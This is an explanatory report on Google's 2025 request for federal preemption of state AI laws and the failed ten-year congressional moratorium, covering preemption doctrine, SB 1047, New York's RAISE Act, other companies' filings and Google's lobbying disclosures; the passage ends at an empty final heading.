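# Google's push for federal preemption of US state AI laws in 2025

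## What is federal preemption, and which state AI laws were at stake in 2025?

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can legislate for the whole country on subjects such as interstate commerce, and each state can also regulate companies that do business within its borders. By early 2025, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, while state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills. That March, Google, which develops the Gemini models, asked the White House to support a federal law overriding state laws that affect the most advanced AI models. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a much broader ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate later removed.

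### How federal law overrides state law

Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's laws conflict with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. It is implied when a court infers from a statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. A court may find that federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law, as the Supreme Court has found for nuclear safety. A court may also find that a state law conflicts with federal law, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's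 goals.

A court can infer preemption only from a federal scheme, and there was hardly one for AI. Companies that wanted relief from state AI laws therefore had to seek an express preemption clause from Congress, and the wording of such clauses matters a good deal. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. In 2016 the Court suggested that this presumption does not apply to express clauses, and lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly to read that suggestion.

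The wording also determines how far states can still regulate. Under a federal floor, Congress sets a minimum and states may go further. A statute can do this through a savings clause, which a Duke University guide (2022) defines as a provision that limits a statute's preemptive effect by making clear which kinds of state law survive. With a floor for AI, California could require more of a developer than Congress did.

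Under a federal ceiling, Congress sets a standard that businesses must meet, and states may not add to it. For example, the Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids states to impose requirements on slaughterhouses that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has held that this phrase bars a state rule even if a slaughterhouse could comply with both the state and federal rules.

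Congress can also bar state regulation and put no federal rule in its place. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* (2025), in the newsletter Obsolete, describes this as something Congress "has never really done before". That seems too strong. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 largely freed domestic air travel from economic regulation, and to keep the states from undoing that, it prohibited state laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Congress used nearly the same words for trucking in 1994. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, an essay in favor of preemption, add the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from placing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. (Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon partly fund, according to Obsolete.)

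Still, these precedents are narrower than a bar on state AI laws would be. They concerned prices, routes and taxes, and federal agencies kept regulating the safety of aircraft and trucks. A general bar on state AI laws would also cover safety rules, and AI has no comprehensive federal safety law. In that respect, Obsolete is right that Congress would have been doing something new.

Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state legislatures. A preemption clause worded as an order to the states must therefore give private parties a right or impose a restriction on them. As Adkins and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court reads the airline statute as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. By the same reasoning, a bar on state AI laws would have to give AI companies a right to operate free of those laws.

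The general arguments over preemption are much older than AI. Supporters want one set of rules for companies that sell nationally, and they trust the expertise of federal agencies over that of state legislatures and juries. Opponents want states to be able to try out policies, think state governments answer more directly to voters, and point out that state courts help compensate people whom a federal regulator failed to protect.

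### Safety duties for frontier developers

A few state bills put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them.

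Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have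 brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The drafters evidently anticipated preemption, since one section said the act would not apply wherever federal law preempted it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He added that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The veto was a win for the industry, but it left open the possibility of a later California law. By Newsom's count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Frazier and Thierer argue that a law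 like this one would in effect have set the rules for AI development across the country.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 5, 2025, about a week before Google wrote to the White House. *The RAISE Act* (2025), by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, traces the bill to California's SB 1047 and notes that it used the same thresholds of computing power and cost. As introduced, it would have required large developers to have a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, protect employees who flagged risks, and report serious incidents.

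Legislators then trimmed the bill. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) had no audit or whistleblower section. It kept the written safety protocol, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting unsupervised. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

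New York's RAISE Act was pending throughout spring 2025. The legislature passed it that June, and it became law in December. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the state later brought it closer to SB 53, the frontier safety law that California enacted in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

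### Automated decisions, deepfakes and children

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, regulates the use of AI in decisions about people, regardless of a model's size or capability. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer writing in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), calls it the first comprehensive state AI law. The version passed in May 2024 covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Both the developers of these systems and the businesses that deploy them had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups. Deployers also had to assess a system's impact, keep records, and tell people when a system was helping to decide their case.

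Critics such as Frazier and Thierer argue that terms like "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions" are open-ended, and that repeating them with small variations in many states would leave companies unsure of their duties. When Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed his state's bill, he also warned that differing state laws would burden developers and deployers, and he urged Congress to pass a federal law that would limit and preempt them. Legislators in over a dozen states still considered consumer-protection bills in 2025, many similar to Colorado's. None of the broad algorithmic-discrimination bills became law that year, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Colorado postponed its own act to June 2026 after attempts to scale it back ended without a compromise.

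Most of the state laws that did pass dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, or with child safety. In early 2025, Minnesota legislators considered several bills to stop websites and apps from letting users "nudify" a photograph. Texas's SB 441, enacted that year, requires AI apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and to remind them every three hours to take a break.

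These differences affect which "state AI laws" a federal proposal would preempt. A federal law limited to frontier models would have preempted the RAISE Act but not a Texas deepfake law. A general bar on state AI regulation could have preempted both, depending on its exceptions.

### How many bills were there?

In the first week of March 2025, MultiState was tracking 781 AI-related bills in 47 states. Companies and commentators repeated that number in the spring, and it was still in circulation at the end of March. OpenAI cited it in comments to the White House, asking for relief from "the 781 and counting" bills. By May 9, Frazier and Thierer put the total at 1,000, although their count included some federal bills.

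Both figures are poor measures of what companies faced. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, so its count includes bills to set up study committees, budget items for AI education, and measures on self-driving cars and facial recognition. Some of the bills promote AI. Byte Back's *2025 by the numbers* (2025) counted 459 bills in 45 states on March 23, far fewer than MultiState had counted earlier that month.

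Most bills also fail. Usually, under 15 percent of state bills become law, according to MultiState. Its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports that 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced that year were enacted, or about 12 percent. Of the 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes. Only 28 placed any mandate on private companies that develop or deploy AI, about one for every 43 bills introduced, and most of those 28 were specific to one industry or use. The ratio slightly overstates the failure rate because some states introduce the same bill in both chambers and MultiState counts each copy.

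The industry's complaint could still be valid even if the number of laws was low, because one statute modeled on SB 1047 could matter more to a frontier developer than a hundred deepfake laws. In March 2025, nobody could know which bills would become law.

### The White House asks for comments

Google's request followed from an executive order that President Donald Trump issued on January 23, 2025, three days into his second term. The order gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then invited public comments. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on OSTP's behalf on February 6, describes the plan's purpose as sustaining American dominance in AI and ensuring that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" do not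 hamper private innovation. Anyone, including companies, academics, and state and local governments, could submit a response of up to 15 pages through March 15.

The notice suggested some twenty topics, including chips, energy, export controls, and "regulation and governance," but not state law. Several large companies brought up preemption anyway. According to the law firm Mintz's report *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (March 2025), an organization of state legislators opposed preemption, arguing that the states had built expertise and tested frameworks the federal government could learn from.

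The figure of 8,755 was an early count. When OSTP published the comments in April, the White House (2025) reported more than 10,000, and NITRD, the federal office that collected them, lists 10,068 after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

The plan could not itself override any state law. That takes an act of Congress, or a regulation that an agency issues under one. By commenting on the plan, a company could hope to gain the administration's support for such an act. Google submitted its 12 pages of comments on March 13, two days before the deadline.

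## What did Google ask the White House for in March 2025?

Google's request for federal preemption takes up one paragraph on page 5 of its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Most of the response covers other topics, such as electricity for data centers, export controls, copyright and government purchases of AI. Google wrote three sentences about state laws, one of them on privacy, and more than twice as many words about patents granted in error.

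### The reasons Google gave

Google's main argument for preemption is that a "fragmented regulatory environment" would slow AI development. It adds that preemption is "properly a federal prerogative" and would ensure a national framework for frontier models that protects national security and lets American companies innovate. The filing as a whole is about competition between countries. Google warns that America's lead in AI "is not assured" and complains that policymakers have paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" while often ignoring the harm misguided regulation does.

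Google hardly argues for any of this. It names no state law or bill, gives no example of two that conflict, and does not estimate compliance costs or explain why frontier models are a federal matter. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a similar request and gave reasons. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argues that the market for AI models is inherently national and affects commerce, national security and foreign relations, which are federal responsibilities. Google probably had similar reasons in mind. Its submission may be brief because of the 15-page limit and the long list of suggested topics.

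The paragraph also omits details that determine what a preemption clause does. Google does not say whether the federal law should be a floor or a ceiling, though "unified" suggests a ceiling, and it does not list any kinds of state law that should survive. It also does not define a frontier model, whereas SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both defined one by computing power and cost.

Google also left unclear whether federal rules would have to exist before state laws were preempted. It wrote that preemption "would ensure a unified national framework", as though removing the state laws would be enough to create one. This may just be loose drafting. But Google did not make preemption conditional on Congress or an agency first adopting national standards, a condition one of its trade associations had set two days earlier.

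### Which state laws did Google mean?

Google describes the laws it wants to override in three different ways, and the descriptions do not cover the same laws.

In the executive summary, Google asked for preemption of "a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development". It used almost the same words in a blog post about the filing. This wording would cover laws governing how developers train, test and secure their most capable models, such as the RAISE Act, or SB 1047 if Governor Newsom had signed it. It would not cover Colorado's law on automated decisions, Texas's law on sexual deepfakes or California's law on companion chatbots.

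In the paragraph's heading, Google calls for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws, "especially for frontier AI development". The word "especially" gives frontier development priority without limiting the request to it, so Congress could follow this advice by preempting all of the laws just mentioned.

In the body of the paragraph, Google asks for preemption of "state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". This requires a link to a frontier model, so a state could presumably still regulate a small, specialized system. But a law can affect a frontier model without being about its development. If a company builds a hiring tool on Gemini, Colorado's law affects how the company may use the model, and perhaps what Google has to tell the company. California's chatbot law affects any frontier model that powers a companion chatbot. Even an ordinary consumer-protection statute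 could qualify if a court applied it to a developer. Since many AI products run on frontier models, a federal law drafted in these terms might leave the states little to regulate.

News articles described the scope of Google's request differently. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* described it as a request to preempt "state-level AI laws", without mentioning frontier models. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* quoted the narrower wording from the summary.

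The narrow reading seems more natural, since Google used narrow wording in both of the short versions that most people would read, and every version mentions frontier AI. There is also no reason to expect a comment to the White House to be as precise as a bill. Still, the request itself uses the broad wording, which left Google room to support a much wider law later without contradicting its filing.

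### What would have replaced the state laws?

Passages throughout the filing give a fair idea of Google's "unified national framework," but those on testing, liability and disclosure come from a chapter on international policy and are partly advice for governments in general.

Google wants the federal government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where it has special expertise, namely national security, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would help create "voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks". The department would also develop safety benchmarks and write guidelines on security and "responsible scaling", the practice of strengthening safeguards as models become more capable. Google also wants an international norm, which it calls "test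 once, run everywhere", under which developers work with their home governments on such tests and other countries accept the results. It says governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models.

Google prefers sector-specific rules for uses of AI, on the grounds that autocorrect does not pose the same risks as a healthcare application in an emergency room. It wants regulators to build on each sector's existing rules and intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, took this to mean that Google would accept federal regulation of specific applications. Axios took it as a preference for existing regulations over a new set of laws. The text partly supports both readings, because Google allows for new rules on applications but expects regulators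 to prove they are needed.

On liability, Google says that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step. It points out that a developer often cannot see how a business is using its model. It goes further and says that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Developers would instead give businesses the documentation they need to meet their own obligations, such as an account of how the model was trained.

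Google was wary of mandatory disclosure. It suggested that policymakers encourage model cards, short public documents describing a model and its limits, which it said were already an industry norm. It opposed mandates that would expose trade secrets, let competitors copy a product, or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, took a harder line. In a filing mostly about copyright, it asked the administration to prohibit governments from compelling access to source code, algorithms and datasets, and called for resistance to "undue regulatory burdens" from state and federal legislation. Google did not put its position that way in its own filing.

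Finally, Google asks for "a national approach to privacy", because differing state laws leave companies unsure of their duties. It wants federal rules that exempt publicly available information, which developers use to train models. Meyer reads this as a second request for preemption, aimed at state privacy laws. That reading is reasonable because Google makes the request directly after asking for preemption of AI laws and introduces it with "similarly", though it does not use the word "preemption" there.

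### How much of this would bind a developer?

Very little of what Google proposed would bind AI developers. A developer could decline the evaluations and ignore the guidelines, and nobody could penalize it for publishing a model card with little detail. Sector rules mostly bind the hospital, bank or employer that uses the AI, and they bind Google only where it sells in a regulated sector. A federal privacy law would govern how developers handle personal data, but not whether a model is safe to release. The nearest thing to a new duty on developers is the documentation for business customers, but even this is only advice about what should happen "to the extent a government imposes" obligations on high-risk systems.

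New York's RAISE Act, then before the legislature, would have required large developers to have a safety protocol and report incidents by a deadline, and would have banned them from releasing unreasonably risky models. Google's filing contains no binding federal equivalent to any of these rules. As written, the proposal would have replaced mandatory state rules for frontier developers with voluntary federal ones.

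The most serious criticism of the filing concerns safety. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told TechTarget that if a federal framework leaves out safety, company executives will make those decisions, which Corso called a "big risk". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* focuses on liability, saying that Google would not want to be held responsible if someone used a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen. It also correctly observes that the word "safety" appears only once in Google's filing, but this proves little because Google discusses many of the same dangers under the heading of national security.

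Google's position has some merit, because the law does not usually hold the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible for every crime a customer commits with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues offer computers as a comparison, since the law punishes people who use them to hurt others but does not dictate how to build them.

However, Google's own principle about control seems to support holding developers responsible for the worst risks. The developer decides which dangerous abilities to test for, which safeguards to build in, and whether to release the model. Its customers control none of these decisions, which SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were largely about. For the Gemini app, Google both develops the model and offers it to the public. One can agree that a developer should not answer for everything its users do and still want a law that requires it to test for catastrophic misuse before release.

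A national framework could have included such a requirement. According to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, proposed federal legislation aimed at large models that could threaten national security. Google's narrow wording had roughly the same scope.

### How did other companies' requests compare?

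OpenAI (2025), which filed on the same day as Google, was more explicit about the exchange it wanted. Companies would join a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government and share what they were learning about risks and capabilities. In return, they would receive protection from liability, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI gave the vetoed SB 1047 as the example and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. The scope of the proposed preemption is unclear, because OpenAI also wrote of relief from all 781 AI-related bills then in circulation. But OpenAI attached a condition that Google did not, since a company that stayed out of the partnership would apparently have remained subject to state law.

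The word "moratorium" came from TechNet, a trade association that represents technology executives. Obsolete lists Google among TechNet's members, along with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. On March 11, TechNet (2025) asked the federal government for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. The proposal was much narrower than the ban the House passed in May, and it would have left states some room to deal with high-risk consumer applications where existing law had clear gaps.

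However, membership is weak evidence of what a company wants, as Anthropic's example shows. Anthropic (2025) did not ask for preemption, and mentioned state governments only when discussing permits for energy projects and data centers. Both companies wanted the federal government to be able to test powerful models, but only Anthropic said that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there is evidence of critical national security risks.

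The table below compares the main requests. The wording for Meta's request comes from Obsolete, which also reported that Amazon and Microsoft made no explicit request.

| Organization | Position on state AI laws | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Preempt laws that "affect" frontier models, with a national framework focused on security | Own filing |
| OpenAI | Preempt frontier security rules for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | Own filing |
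| Meta | Preempt laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" | Obsolete |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal government regulates the model market; states police harmful conduct | Own summary |
| TechNet | Moratorium on frontier development laws until national standards exist | Own filing |
| Amazon | Complains of a "growing patchwork"; no explicit request for preemption | Obsolete |
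| Microsoft | Does not mention preemption | Obsolete |
| Anthropic | Does not ask for preemption; open to mandatory federal testing | Own filing |

Meta's request looks the broadest, because it depends on the administration's agenda and isn't limited to frontier models. Google's is vaguer than OpenAI's and TechNet's, but it was hardly unusual. Axios reported that IBM also asked for federal legislation to preempt state AI laws, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds Uber and JPMorgan Chase to the companies seeking preemption, though neither is known for building frontier models. Unlike the others, Anthropic was willing to accept a binding federal rule on testing.

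### What did the AI Action Plan say about state laws?

The White House published the plan in July 2025, a few weeks after the Senate voted to remove the moratorium. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* lists the plan's official authors as OSTP director Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto czar David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They shared the industry's complaint. Andrews, a reporter for the privacy association IAPP, quotes them as saying that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether the bureaucracy is state or federal.

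The White House's AI Action Plan proposed a much milder remedy than preemption. It recommended that AI-related federal funding not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but said that states should remain free to pass "prudent laws" that did not hold innovation back too much.

So Google did not get what it had asked for. The plan did not call on Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models, and New York could still enact and enforce the RAISE Act. Withholding federal money gives a state a reason not to regulate, but leaves its laws in force. Even that pressure may have been slight at the time. The Institute for Law & AI, which welcomed the plan's retreat from the "maximalist position" of the moratorium, found it hard to identify any significant AI-related federal funding that states were receiving. However, the recommendation applied to "burdensome" AI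 regulations of every kind, so it covered more than the narrow version of Google's request.

Google got more of what it wanted on other subjects. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* praised the plan for streamlining permits for data centers and energy projects, and for strengthening safety testing. Google had also asked for permitting reform and federal evaluations, but it is unclear how much credit its filing deserves, since several companies had made similar requests. IAPP's *AI in every home*, which compared the plan with 755 comments from organizations, also found recommendations that seemed to come mainly from the administration's own priorities. The executive branch could start on permits and testing by itself, but preemption needed Congress, where the Senate had just rejected a far broader version by 99 votes to 1.

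## What part did Google play in the fight over the ten-year moratorium?

Most of the evidence about Google's part concerns groups and lobbyists working on its behalf. INCOMPAS, a trade association that includes Google, campaigned openly for the moratorium, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google were urging the Senate to pass it. Google's own lobbying reports show that it lobbied on the bill containing the moratorium, but not which parts of that very large bill it lobbied on.

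### How the moratorium moved through Congress

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first text of the moratorium late on Sunday, May 11, 2025, inside President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to Claims Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill*, the text put a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It did not single out frontier models and created no federal rules to replace the state ones. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to bring AI into federal agencies.

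Estimates of how many laws were at risk varied. Obsolete cites an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen that put the number above 200. The Markup, a news site, cites Stanford researchers who counted 131 AI regulations enacted in 43 states since 2016. It also says that California had 20 laws at risk and 30 more bills pending.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later admitted she had not read the AI provision. "I would have voted no if I had known this was in there," Greene said in a statement that AppleInsider quotes. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, though party leaders might have dropped the moratorium to save it.

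Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which let them pass the bill by simple majority. Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, which keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with federal spending, so the House text was unlikely to survive. In early June, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, got around this by making the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding from BEAD, the federal broadband program, would have to observe a "temporary pause" on their AI laws.

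The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that this version complied. This surprised even some Republicans, as Vice President JD Vance and Senator John Cornyn had both predicted that the moratorium would fail at this stage. A few days later, the parliamentarian reopened the question because of a dispute over how much money a state could lose. The earlier wording might have let the Commerce Department take back money from the existing $42.5 billion BEAD fund even from states that refused the new $500 million. Under the revised wording, a state risked its share of BEAD only if it accepted some of the new money.

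Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had vowed to remove the provision from the bill. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years. The compromise exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

The deal collapsed almost at once. Blackburn joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the no vote. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

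### What the 99–1 vote shows

The tally makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Tillis cast the only vote against the amendment, so Cruz must have voted to strike a moratorium he had spent weeks trying to save.

The contest was much closer than the final vote. With Democrats united against the bill, Republicans could lose only three of their senators, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) found at least four with reservations about the moratorium. The compromise was an attempt to win Blackburn back. Once it failed, the amendment to remove the moratorium probably had a majority, and the moratorium's remaining supporters had little to gain by publicly backing an unpopular provision that was about to lose.

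The vote shows that this moratorium could not hold a Senate majority in its final form, not that 99 senators opposed federal preemption. The Senate never voted on a law like the one Google had described in March. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying for preemption. By November, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering using the annual defense bill to pass it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

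### Which laws would each version have blocked?

The table shows whether each proposal would have stopped states from enforcing three laws: New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, Colorado's act on automated decisions, and Texas's SB 441 on sexual deepfakes.

| Law | Google's March request | House text | Revised Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Yes | Only if New York took the new money |
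| AI Act (Colorado) | No on the narrow wording; partly on the broad wording | Yes | Only if Colorado took the new money |
| SB 441 (Texas) | No on the narrow wording; perhaps on the broad wording | Yes for the duty to remove deepfakes; no for criminal penalties | Perhaps, if Texas took the new money |

The House text covered the RAISE Act, which regulates AI models; Colorado's act, which regulates automated decision systems; and SB 441, which puts duties on AI apps. The version that passed the House made exceptions for provisions carrying criminal penalties and for general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Those exceptions would have still allowed prosecutions for making sexual deepfakes, but neither the RAISE Act nor Colorado's act is a general law.

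Under the revised Senate text, the moratorium's effect on a state depended first on whether the state accepted new BEAD broadband funding. Obsolete reports that New York's entire BEAD allocation equals 0.3 percent of its state budget, while Montana's equals 22 percent. New York could easily have turned down the new funding and kept the RAISE Act. If it had accepted, the act would have been unenforceable for five years, because none of the exemptions covers catastrophic risk.

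SB 441 is a harder case. The exemptions for children's safety and personal likeness seem to cover it, but its deadline for removing deepfakes clearly burdens an AI app, and a court would have had to decide whether that burden was undue. A coalition of more than 130 organizations argued that laws written in response to AI "burden AI systems by design" and so could not qualify for the exemptions. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements published by opponents on the Senate Commerce Committee, also quotes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which thought the text would still threaten Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Blackburn had wanted to save that law, which protects musicians against unauthorized AI imitation.

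The Senate version was a poor match for Google's March request. Google had most clearly asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged three frontier bills to be the most significant state proposals still pending after the vote. But the biggest efforts to regulate these models were in California and New York, large states that could afford to refuse the money. The House version would have blocked their laws outright, along with many that had nothing to do with frontier development.

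### Objections and replies

Many opponents objected mainly to the absence of federal rules. On May 16, a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general told Congress that it was irresponsible to stop all state action while Congress failed to act (Insurance Journal, 2025). Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs INCOMPAS and supported the moratorium, replied in *Empowering States and Securing America’s Leadership in the AI Era* that a pause "starts the clock" and pushes Congress to write a national framework.

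This reply is not very convincing, because companies already free of state AI laws have less reason to press for federal ones, and ten years is a long deadline. Pickering's essay also cites the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a model, and notes that Congress extended it and eventually made it permanent. That worked out well for online commerce, but it would hardly reassure anyone who feared that a temporary pause on AI laws would become permanent.

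Republican critics also objected on federalism grounds. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the Senate proposal, and Greene called the moratorium "a violation of state rights". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, said the moratorium could undermine the constitutional role of state legislatures. Pickering replied that the Senate version let each state decide whether to take the money.

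That was formally true of the Senate version but not of the House version, which gave states no choice. In practice, poorer and more rural states would have found the money hardest to refuse. The law professor Gabe Weil pointed out that in many states the governor alone could have accepted the deal, and the state would have been bound by it for years after that governor left office.

Some senators had narrower concerns. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought a decade "might be a little long", and Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians. Cruz tried to accommodate them. A June 25 draft specified that states could still pass "tech-neutral laws" that happen to affect AI, such as general consumer protection laws, and the compromise four days later cut the moratorium to five years and added the exemptions. The shorter term largely met Johnson's objection, but the exemptions did less for Blackburn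 because they were subject to a burden test.

In May, 140 civil society organizations wrote to House leaders that, under the moratorium, a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and still be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". Supporters replied that states would keep broad authority to protect privacy and ensure fairness. The letter overstated its case, because general laws would still have applied to AI companies. The complaint about the June compromise was better founded. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) warned that the burden test undercut the exemptions, and companies would have had an incentive to argue this in court.

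### What the lobbying reports show

The strongest evidence about Google comes from the quarterly reports that lobbyists must file under federal law. Congress considered the moratorium almost entirely within the second quarter of 2025. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, reproduces the list of issues in Google's report for that quarter. The list includes "Budget Reconciliation - H.R.1 - One Big Beautiful Bill Act", the bill that contained the moratorium. It also includes "Generative AI", "AI principles" and "Generative AI safety and privacy issues". It does not mention the moratorium or the preemption of state AI laws.

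Google therefore lobbied on the bill, but it had reasons to do so besides the moratorium. The same list includes the tax treatment of research spending and of certain foreign income, both of which the bill changed. The entry doesn't show whether, or how often, Google's lobbyists raised state AI laws when discussing H.R. 1 that spring.

The entries may not reflect what Google was working on at the time. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on January 20, 2026, covers the last quarter of 2025 but still lists H.R. 1, which Trump had signed months earlier. It also lists the continuing appropriations for fiscal year 2025, which had ended in September. Google probably carries old entries forward from one report to the next, but it also adds new ones. The later report names several AI bills missing from the earlier one, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a bill on the transparency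 of foundation models, but it still does not list state preemption.

By contrast, Anthropic reported lobbying on the AI provisions of the reconciliation bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). Companies could evidently be this specific in their lobbying reports.

The reports may also leave out lobbying by some of Google's most senior advocates. *Working the Refs*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the industry, found that Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services, in early 2020, and that this removed lobbying by Google's executives from the disclosures. Google Client Services filed the 2025 reports, so they might not show a Google executive's call to a senator about the moratorium.

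Google's lobbying spending is even less informative. Google reported $3.17 million for the second quarter, while Congress was debating the moratorium, behind Meta's $5.8 million and Amazon's $4.5 million. It spent more in each of the next two quarters, with $3.6 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $3.35 million in the fourth. These totals cover lobbying on everything from online advertising to subsea cables, so a few meetings about the moratorium would barely have affected them.

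### INCOMPAS and the Financial Times report

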